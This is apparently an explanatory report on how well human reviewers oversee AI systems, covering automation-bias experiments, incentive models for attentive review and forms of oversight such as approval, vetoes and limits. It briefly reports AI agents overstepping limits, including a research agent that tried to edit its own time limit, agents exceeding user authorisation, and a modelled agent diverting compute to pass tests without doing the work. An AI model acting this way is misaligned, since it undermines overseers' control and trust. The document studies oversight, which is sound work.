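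The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke, so careful engineers protecting their own production systems might do much better. A checker could reach 89% by blocking nearly everything, but Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this one blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

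Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model regraded them and marked 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions as containing seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Developers judge a plan against what they want done, which they know well, and they do so once instead of dozens of times. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

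If the insurer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, review would break even at one error in 68 claims instead of one in 300. At that catch rate, once the system improves, each £6 review would prevent an average of only £5.71 of harm, even among the riskiest tenth of claims.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alert. A missed error does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have been tired or rushed, lacked a document, or no longer known how to decide the case.

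| Cause | What happens | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The recommendation displaces the reviewer's own judgment | Give comparable reviewers the same cases with a wrong recommendation and with none |
| Loss of vigilance | Checking gets worse after a long run of correct decisions | Place similar seeds at random points in a shift and again after a break |
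| Time pressure | The reviewer could find the error but runs out of time | Give randomly chosen reviewers twelve minutes instead of six |
| Lack of information | Nothing on the screen reveals the error | Add the missing documents for randomly chosen reviewers, with enough time to read them |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer gets the case wrong even with a full file, ample time and no AI | Compare unaided decisions with the same person's earlier ones |

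A reviewer who does badly without AI may have lost the skill or may never have had it. An organisation cannot easily tell which if it kept no results of unaided reviews from before it introduced the AI.

Wrong AI recommendations can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, and its results can't be used as a detection rate for a real product.

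The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At the insurer, a reviewer who can approve a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it faces a similar obstacle.

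The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In an online experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that trained pathology experts relied more on AI suggestions under time pressure but did not show automation bias more often. People in a hurry may rely more on both good and bad advice. An organisation that gives its reviewers more time should therefore check whether they catch more errors, since they may take longer to reach the same decisions.

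### Experiments in benefits, medicine and hiring

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had written in advance, of which between 53% and 100% were correct.

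Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of answers right. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%, while those with the worst got 57%. Caseworkers followed wrong advice even on the questions that the unaided group found easiest, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. They also ignored good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions with a chatbot that was always right, compared with 22% for the unaided group. Their main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones, so a warning to trust the AI less might lead them to follow less wrong advice but ignore more good advice.

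*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions. Physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

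Because the physicians first answered without help, the counts also help separate automation bias from lack of knowledge. They imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). Of the other 61 decisions, the physicians were wrong from the start in 44 and gave up a right answer in 17. Most of the failures therefore came from not knowing the answer, so discouraging deference to the AI would not have fixed them.

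The citations were useful but could also mislead. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians' own ratings determined how the cases were grouped, some of the difference may come from questions that were already misleading.

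In hiring, a reviewer may face a bias that is visible only across many decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 résumé-screening tasks. They had four minutes per task to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The main candidates had similar qualifications, so almost any single choice was defensible.

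A larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had a similar result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions, and the participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. Their 45% rate of disagreement would look like vigorous oversight in a management report, even though it was no higher for the biased system.

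### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

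In two tasks from one of those experiments, the AI was 73% accurate. People classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

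Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative systems (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks, so individual figures may contain errors.

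In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor dividing the work between person and AI had a significant effect on performance, although only three experiments had assigned them separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 update, both were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. These comparisons are exploratory, and other features of the experiments might explain the results.

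The recent experiments fit the overall pattern. In the dermatology study, the AI was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of diagnosis from the same year. In that trial, AI helped physicians whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians with AI help showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

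False overrides, in which reviewers reverse correct decisions, matter more as errors become rarer. If the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors, they create more errors than they correct when they reverse more than 1.2% of correct decisions at the original error rate. After the system improves, that threshold falls to 0.12%.

### Green's argument that review can legitimise bad systems

If reviewers miss most errors, a rule that requires review may do more than waste money. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument goes as follows:

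1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on the understanding that a person can oversee or overrule them.
2. That protects the public only if people can correct the algorithm's errors, biases and lack of flexibility.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and often do no better with explanations or training.
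4. The presence of a reviewer nevertheless reassures officials and the public, who then examine the algorithm less closely.
5. Oversight requirements can therefore help a flawed algorithm into use, or keep it there, without making it safe.

Green adds that they also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green replies that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the scores out of sentencing until the tool improved. He also objects to guidance that expects reviewers to disagree with a system regularly, arguing that if an algorithm needs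 many overrides before anyone will trust it, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

The later experiments mostly support the third premise, although unreliable review can still be worth paying for. At a 2% error rate, review pays for itself several times over at the insurer, but it leaves 80 errors and £240,000 of harm a day. Deciding whether review is worth its cost is separate from deciding whether the reviewed system is good enough to use, and Green complains that policymakers treat the presence of a reviewer as settling the second question.

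The fourth premise, a claim about how officials and the public react, has less support. Green backs it with court rulings, agency statements and a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. These examples show people using human review to defend a system, but they don't establish that the system would have been rejected without it. An experiment could test this by asking officials to assess the same flawed system with and without a promise of human review, but none of the experiments above did.

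Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the reviewers, and he expects that better design could improve review somewhat, for instance by having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion.

### When the reviewer knows something the system doesn't

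One reply to Green is that review works when reviewers have information the AI lacks and time to use it. A claims handler who can phone the customer may learn that the "missing" receipt is in a relative's name. Successful review has been reported in child welfare. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine mentions UK experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The opinion article also argues that oversight often fails and that the law should require tests of it.

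The experiments support part of this reply. In the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, combining people with AI helped where people were better than the AI at the task, and private information can make them better. But the benefits experiment is evidence against a looser version of the reply, that competent reviewers are enough. When caseworkers saw wrong suggestions, they fell furthest below the control group on the easiest questions, so general competence did not protect them.

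None of the experiments in benefits, medicine or hiring really tests the reply, because the participants had no private facts about the client, patient or candidate to weigh against the AI's advice. The testers in Anthropic's study also lacked the knowledge developers have of their own projects. The low detection rates are therefore good evidence about reviewers who look at the same material as the system, as many do, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can examine the patient or call the customer.

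Given such uncertainty, Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand, which means testing people and system together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose choosing the cheapest review policy that reaches a target level of reliability, then checking it on new cases. In their example of clinical audits, two AI systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time without review. To reach 76%, one needed people to check 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%. The method needs a model of the human reviewers, however, so an organisation still has to find out how good its own reviewers are.

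The insurer could test the reply directly by seeding wrong decisions on closed claims for which it has notes of a call to the customer. It would randomly assign reviewers to four groups, which would get six or twelve minutes per claim, with or without the notes. With 400 seeded errors per group, the margin of error for comparing any two groups would be about seven percentage points. If the notes raise the detection rate only when reviewers have twelve minutes, the insurer needs to pay for both. If neither helps, longer reviews and fuller files would waste money, and the case for Green's advice to fix the system or stop using it would be much stronger.

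## Why attentive review costs more as AI gets more accurate

Longer reviews and fuller files help only if reviewers use them, and the insurer's records do not show whether they do. A careless approval is still correct whenever the system is right. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where one party pays for another's effort but observes only the result. More accurate AI makes the problem worse because the result depends less on the reviewer.

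### The contracting paradox

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that when AI fails rarely and unpredictably, people have to check output that is almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the insurer's £6 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time, whether or not the reviewer concentrates. Concentrating is tiring, so reviewers will do it only for another £3 a claim. If they concentrate, they catch 60% of errors; otherwise they catch none. The insurer pays a reward R for every claim that ends with a correct decision. Concentrating raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.6·p, where p is the system's error rate, so reviewers will do it only if 0.6·p·R is at least £3. R must therefore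 be at least £250 at a 2% error rate and £2,500 at 0.2%.

The insurer would owe this reward on nearly every claim, because nearly every decision is correct anyway. At the 2% error rate, an attentive reviewer would earn an average of £248 a claim, and one who approved everything would earn £245. At 10,000 claims a day, the rewards would cost about £2.5 million a day, four times the harm the errors would do without review. After the system improves, the rewards would cost about £25 million a day, to prevent part of £60,000 of harm.

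According to the Wharton article, rational managers may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The insurer would be wrong to keep its old system for that reason, because the old system leaves £24 of harm per claim even with attentive reviewers, while the improved one leaves £6 with no review. But a smaller improvement could make outcomes worse. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1% and reviewers stopped paying attention as a result, the number of errors that take effect would rise from 80 to 100 a day.

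### Why payment for accuracy fails

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort costs the reviewer k(e), which rises at an increasing rate. It produces a detection rate q(e), which rises at a decreasing rate until full effort catches every error. The final output is correct with probability

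1 − p·(1 − q(e))

The employer cannot observe the reviewer's effort, e. It pays W, which is never negative and depends only on which outputs were correct and on any random element, such as a spot check. The reviewer knows p and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus k(e).

Suppose a reviewer's pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer cares only about average pay. If the AI is wrong with probability p, sustaining any given minimum effort requires an expected payment of at least C/p per task, where C is a constant that depends on that effort. Extra effort changes the output only when the AI was wrong, so the reviewer's gain from it shrinks in proportion to p. To compensate, the employer has to raise the reward for each correct output in proportion to 1/p, and it pays that reward on almost every task.

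More elaborate payment rules face a weaker limit. For any rule under which a correct output never reduces pay, Yin and colleagues derive the bound

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C·log(1/p))

Here μ measures how much the reviewer values an amount of money, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the bound is C·log(1/p).

The logarithm comes from how steeply pay has to rise with accuracy. If x is the probability of a correct output, then 1 − x is proportional to p at any given effort, so the value of pay has to rise with x at a rate of at least C/(1 − x). A linear rule has the same slope everywhere, so it needs the steepest required slope even at low accuracy. A curved rule can stay fairly flat at low accuracy and become steep near 100%. Adding up the minimum slopes gives C·log(1/(1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches 1, but slowly. As the error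 rate p falls from 2% to 0.2%, 1/p rises tenfold, while log(1/p) rises by 59%.

The bound applies to random spot checks of ordinary cases and to bonuses for agreeing with another reviewer, because both depend only on whether outputs are correct. If the insurer checked one claim in ten and paid the reviewer only for those, it would need to pay ten times as much for each.

But the proof applies to a single payment rule that must work at every error rate. An employer that knows its current error rate can avoid most of the cost by pooling cases. Suppose the insurer pays a bonus only if a reviewer gets 1,000 claims in a row right, which is about 14 days' work. At a 0.2% error rate, an attentive reviewer manages this 45% of the time and an inattentive one 14% of the time. A bonus of about £9,550 then makes attention worthwhile, at an average cost of £4.29 a claim instead of nearly £2,500.

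Few people would want to work under that scheme. Careful reviewers would lose the bonus more often than they won it, and anyone who noticed a slip on the second day would have no reason to keep checking. The insurer would also have to find out the truth about all 1,000 claims. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that checking outputs adds to the cost of paying for accuracy. For an organisation without the staff to check everything once, this extra checking may be a bigger obstacle than the bonuses.

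The result also depends on the theorem's assumption that pay cannot be negative. At the 0.2% error rate, the insurer could pay £5 a claim and fine the reviewer £2,500 for every wrong decision. An attentive reviewer would lose an average of £2 a claim in fines and an inattentive one £5, so attention would cost the insurer just £3 a claim. But even an attentive reviewer would be fined about once every 18 working days. The assumption is therefore realistic for most employees, but less so for an outside firm that reviews claims under contract and can afford the fines.

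### Payment for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for seeded errors instead. Each case has a probability ρ of being a seed, and a reviewer who corrects it earns a bonus b. The reviewer's best effort then satisfies

ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = k′(e)

The left side is the expected bonus gained from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort to the reviewer. The error rate p does not appear, so the incentive does not weaken as the AI becomes more accurate.

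If 5% of the cases in the insurer's queue are seeds, attention is worthwhile when 0.05 × 0.6 × b is at least £3, so a bonus (b) of £100 per catch is enough. Bonuses would then cost an average of £3 a case at either error rate. Seeding 1% of cases with a £500 bonus would have the same effect. Using more seeds allows smaller, steadier bonuses but takes up more reviewer time.

Reviewers must also be paid for the time they spend on seeds, so attentive review of a real claim costs (£6 + £3)/0.95, or about £9.47, plus the cost of preparing the seeds. This raises the break-even error rate from one in 300 to about one in 190. After the system improves, attentive review would still be worth its cost in the riskiest tenth of claims, where each review prevents £25.20 of harm.

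Yin and colleagues tested a version of their scheme on data from a survey taken after the 2020 US election and on protein data, using the reviewers' answers to estimate averages and other statistics. It matched the precision of the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But the reviewers were simulated and assumed to respond to bonuses as the theory predicts, so the experiments don't show whether real reviewers would. The scheme doesn't depend on predicting the response precisely, because in another test it still did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort.

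The model also assumes that lazy reviewers accept whatever the AI proposes. A lazy claims reviewer could instead reverse every decision, which would catch every seed and earn £5 a case without reading anything. To prevent this, the insurer could require reviewers to say what the mistake is, or deduct about £6 from their bonuses for each false reversal. A much larger deduction would also discourage justified reversals.

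### Seeds that reviewers recognise, and seeds that escape

In the model, reviewers know that seeds exist, how common they are and what they pay, but they must not know which cases are seeds. Yin and colleagues show in an appendix that a reviewer's effort on a real case depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be a seed, and that effort falls to zero if that probability does.

Suppose half of the insurer's seeds are easy to spot because they carry old reference numbers. Only 2.6% of the remaining cases are seeds, so reviewing one of those cases attentively earns £1.54 on average and costs £3. Reviewers would collect the bonuses on the obvious seeds and approve everything else. The insurer would measure a detection rate of 50% while every real error went through. A bonus of £195 would make attentive review worthwhile again, but bonuses would then average about £7.80 a case because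 the insurer would also pay them on the obvious seeds.

Copies of the system's past mistakes are the hardest seeded errors to recognise as planted, but they may run short as the system improves, and staff would then have to invent some. Yin and colleagues see a trade-off when the seeded error is a changed amount of money, because a small change may fall within the range a careful reviewer would accept, while a large one reveals that the error was planted.

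A seeded error can also affect a real person. If the insurer reviews only the riskiest tenth of claims, it needs about 53 seeds a day among 1,000 real claims. Attentive reviewers will approve about 21 of those seeds, while the real claims contain only 14 errors. If the software that holds back approved seeds failed for a day, the test would put more wrong decisions into effect than the AI system itself. Making seeds from closed claims limits the damage, but a customer might still get a letter withdrawing a payment they have already spent. Where an approval takes effect at once, as with a drug order sent straight to a pharmacy, seeding errors may be safe only in a simulation, which reviewers would recognise.

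### Payment for real errors

The insurer could avoid seeds by paying reviewers for each real error they catch. The reward would still have to be £250 at a 2% error rate and £2,500 at 0.2%, but the insurer would pay it only for catches, at an average cost of £3 a claim in both cases. The bound of Yin and colleagues does not rule this out, because the payment depends on the AI's original decision as well as on whether the final decision is correct. The insurer would also need to verify only the decisions that reviewers reverse.

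The drawback is that reviewers would seldom earn a bonus. At 70 claims a day and a 0.2% error rate, an attentive reviewer catches a real error about once every 12 working days. If 5% of claims were seeded with errors, the same reviewer would catch about two a day and earn £210 a day in bonuses. A risk-averse reviewer would want more than £2,500 for a catch that rare, and a new reviewer who found nothing for a month might conclude that there was nothing to find. Bonuses that large would also lead reviewers to dispute more of the insurer's rulings on what counts as an error.

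These problems shrink when errors are concentrated in cases the reviewer knows are risky. In the riskiest tenth of claims, the reward would be £357, and an attentive reviewer would earn it about every second day. The Wharton article makes a similar point about choosing an AI system, which is cheaper to oversee if people can predict which tasks it does well and which it does badly. For a queue like this, paying reviewers for the real errors they catch may well be better than seeding, because it puts no false decisions into circulation. The insurer would still need some seeds or blind second reviews to measure the detection rate.

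### Whether professional duty is enough

All these calculations assume that reviewers weigh effort against pay. But many claims handlers and nurses check carefully because they think it is their job. Whether that motive weakens as AI improves depends on what they care about. A reviewer who wants to prevent harm, and would give up £250 to stop one wrongful refusal, has just enough reason to check carefully at a 2% error rate. At 0.2%, the same concern is worth only 30p a claim. A reviewer who wants to do every review properly has the same reason to check carefully at any error rate.

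The Wharton article asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no data on how reviewers with different motives behave. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). In its fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That fits the theory, but a conscientious person with limited time might do the same, since it makes sense to check less where the AI is more likely to be right. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy for that task was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the other cases, along with the AI's prediction.

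In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, testers made fewer catches as a session went on. That is also consistent with the theory, but the test did not vary what testers earned for a catch. Money improves performance in many kinds of work, but researchers have hardly studied how it affects the checking of AI. An employer could find out by randomly assigning reviewers to flat pay, bonuses for catching seeded errors or bonuses for catching real ones, then using blind second reviews to compare how many real errors each group caught. The contracting paradox is well-supported reasoning about incentives, but no one has yet established that it holds for reviewers.

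### Small differences in ability

Under the same payment rule, some reviewers may check carefully while others don't check at all. At the 2% error rate and a reward of £250 per correct decision, a reviewer who can catch 60% of errors just breaks even by checking carefully. One who can catch only 59% would gain £2.95 for £3 of effort, so this reviewer doesn't check and catches no errors.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse such choices in a model where the worker also decides whether to use AI. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. The task succeeds with probability

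(1 − d)·w + d·a + d·(1 − a)·φ(s)·w

where w is the worker's own success rate and a is the AI's. The share of AI errors that the worker detects, φ(s), rises with effort and with the worker's checking ability. The last term covers errors that the worker detects and then corrects by redoing the task. Worker and institution both value success and dislike failure and effort, but to different degrees.

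For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in ability can tip the balance from one to the other. In the illustration that Huang and colleagues use, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The following cases are calculated from their settings:

| Worker's cost of doing the task | Checking ability | Best choice for the worker | Success rate | Institution's payoff (without AI) |
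|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.27 | Do everything by hand | 75% | 7.1 (7.1) |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | Delegate everything and check lightly | 72% | 6.4 (7.1) |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | Delegate everything and check nothing | 65% | 4.9 (6.9) |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | Delegate everything and check more thoroughly | 76% | 7.5 (6.9) |

Slightly better checking ability makes delegation attractive to the worker in the second row, which leaves the institution worse off. In the third row, unchecked delegation raises the worker's payoff from 2.5 to 3.1, while the institution loses two points. This happens because both workers lose less from a failure than the institution does, not because they are biased or mistaken about the AI.

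Huang and colleagues describe the changes between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation as abrupt. In their model, the decision to delegate is abrupt, but the curves are smooth, so checking effort falls gradually to zero as ability falls. Workers just above and just below the point where checking stops therefore behave almost alike. A sudden change from checked to unchecked delegation requires a fixed cost of attention, like the insurer's £3. How far real attention is all-or-nothing in this way is an empirical question.

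If it does, a team's average detection rate could be misleading. An average of 30% might mean that everyone catches 30% of errors, or that half the reviewers catch 60% and the rest catch none. The insurer would then need to measure each reviewer separately. With seeded errors in 5% of cases, each reviewer would see 100 of them in about six weeks. Raising everyone's bonus might be a poor response, since Huang and colleagues find that stronger incentives for workers can sometimes reduce the institution's payoff, as can better AI.

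### Whether firms buy too little checking

A firm may also decline to pay for attentive review even when the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Suppose customers bear £2,000 of the £3,000 of harm from each error. In the riskiest tenth of claims, an attentive review then saves the insurer £8.40 but costs it £9.47. The insurer would stop reviewing, although each review prevents £25.20 of harm in total. Legal liability can make the firm bear some of the harm that would otherwise fall on customers.

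Motivating people can also become more expensive as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment firms that divide tasks between a worker and a machine and pay the worker when a project succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even if the worker does nothing, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. This raises the worker's rent, meaning pay beyond the cost of their effort. If the machine improves enough, the firm avoids that rent by no longer using the worker, and total welfare can fall because the worker's contribution was worth more than the cost of their effort.

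Firms can also redesign jobs to demand less care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. If care costs the worker an extra £2, the firm has to pay a £10 bonus for success to make care worthwhile. If AI widens the difference to £3, the bonus has to be £15. The firm may prefer to offer a low-paid job that requires little effort, even where both sides would be better off if careful work could be guaranteed. The labour market then reinforces the change, because firms offer fewer good jobs when those jobs are less profitable, which leaves workers with worse alternatives and makes bad jobs easier to fill.

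Replacing the reviewer with software from an outside supplier may only move the incentive problem to the supplier. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a buyer who sees the quality of an AI agent's work but not which model it uses or how much computing it does. An agent paid a share of the value it produces may use a cheap model until that share passes a threshold, then switch to a better one. In simulations with real language models, simple learning programs settled close to the predicted contracts. An insurer that pays little for automated checking may likewise get less checking than it expects.

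Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a more mixed conclusion about whether markets provide too little checking than these models might suggest. In the model in his November 2026 paper, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. Diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding for the agents.

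Each owner ignores the protection that its verification gives to others, which tends to make spending on verification too low. But owners also ignore that when all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. If there were no shared risk, a small cut in verification by all firms would raise welfare, but with that risk, either effect may be larger. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the model, because useful output stays about the same while diversion and the shared risk fall.

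Verification in this model means controlling AI agents, so the wage argument does not directly apply to people who review insurance claims. Pinter also took his main estimates of AI diversion and shared risk from language models' answers, not from data on firms. Neither his paper nor the labour-market models measure how much firms now spend on checking or how much they should. His result does give a reason to consider the two budgets together, because a firm about to buy more AI capacity may do more good by spending part of that money on checking the capacity it already has.

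## How to build human review into a high-stakes process

Even a well-paid, attentive reviewer cannot stop an error that the screen doesn't show, or one that has already taken effect. The design of the process determines what reviewers see, when they see it and what they can do about it.

### What a reviewer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight of AI agents. Reviewers need to know what the system can do and how it tends to fail, observe its steps as well as its result, and control its tools, data and permitted actions. They also need to be able to pause, redirect or reverse the work before a small error grows. This ability to intervene depends on the other three conditions, because it is little use to reviewers who can't tell when to intervene. Builders of the agents that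 Passi and Singh observed had mostly concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Part of their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the flies. Its answer passed because it was within the permitted tolerance. When the team checked the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Anyone who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could easily fail on the next set of flies. The insurer has the same problem if its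 system correctly refuses a claim for a bad reason, because it may wrongly refuse the next customer for the same reason.

The study doesn't measure how often real workplaces lack one of the four conditions, or how much each raises the detection rate. It is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which condition to pay for first.

### The forms of review

An organisation can prevent some errors before the system starts work by capping payments, withholding data or forbidding certain actions. These limits apply to every case without anyone's attention, though they take some design time and block some useful work. They stop only errors that somebody foresaw. A £5,000 cap on automatic payments doesn't help a customer whose valid £3,000 claim the system refuses. The system must also be unable to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe a test by Sakana AI in which a research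 agent ran into a time limit and tried to edit the code to extend it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing the permitted behaviour into a specification that separate software enforces, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent keeping to its own limits.

Requiring a person to approve the plan can catch a misunderstood goal before any work begins. One review covers many later actions, but the reviewer has to know the task well and the work has to wait. Plan approval fails when the agent departs from the plan. In the fruit-fly task, the right plan was simple, but the agent went wrong in carrying it out. Agents also revise their plans as they work, so an approval should lapse when the plan changes in any way that matters.

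A person who approves actions one at a time can stop a particular payment or deletion. The cost of review rises with the number of actions, and the reviewer's attention may fall, as it seemed to in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. This kind of review can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, each acceptable on its own. Ten payments of £900 to the same builder may each look fine to a reviewer who sees them separately.

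Under a delay with a veto, the system decides at once, but its decision takes effect later unless somebody objects. Suppose the insurer holds ordinary refusals for two days. Reviewers won't read most of them, so the delay does little about isolated errors, but it helps much more with a repeated fault, such as the update that misreads 100 claims a day. With random checks on 1% of low-risk claims, reviewers have about a 70% chance of finding that fault within two days, before any of the wrong letters has gone out. The drawback is that every customer with a refusal waits two days longer to hear about it and challenge it. The veto also requires someone to be assigned to check refusals during those two days, because they take effect if nobody objects.

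Live monitoring works only if problems show up in a few signals. A researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. For the insurer, a jump in refusals for one type of claim would be a useful signal, but a slow rise in wrong refusals might not show at all. Monitoring also requires staff on duty whenever the system runs, and false alarms lead them to ignore the alerts.

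With escalation, the system stops and refers the case to a reviewer, so reviewers spend time only on the cases they are sent. Escalation cannot catch errors that the system makes confidently, and a single cause can trigger many escalations at once.

People who review an AI's actions afterwards can repair reversible errors and prevent similar ones, but they need good records and time to read them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain its own steps is a poor substitute for reading the log, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

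### Matching the form to the decision

If people can undo an error cheaply, they can review the decision after it takes effect. If they can't, somebody has to approve it first or a limit has to rule it out. Severity determines how much delay and reviewer time is worth accepting. Speed can rule out approval altogether. When waiting a minute would itself do harm, people have to choose a safe default in advance and let the system apply it. At the insurer, the choices might look like this:

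| Decision | Can people undo an error? | Time available | Harm from an error | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £200 for a broken phone | Usually | Days | Low | Payment cap, with a sample reviewed afterwards |
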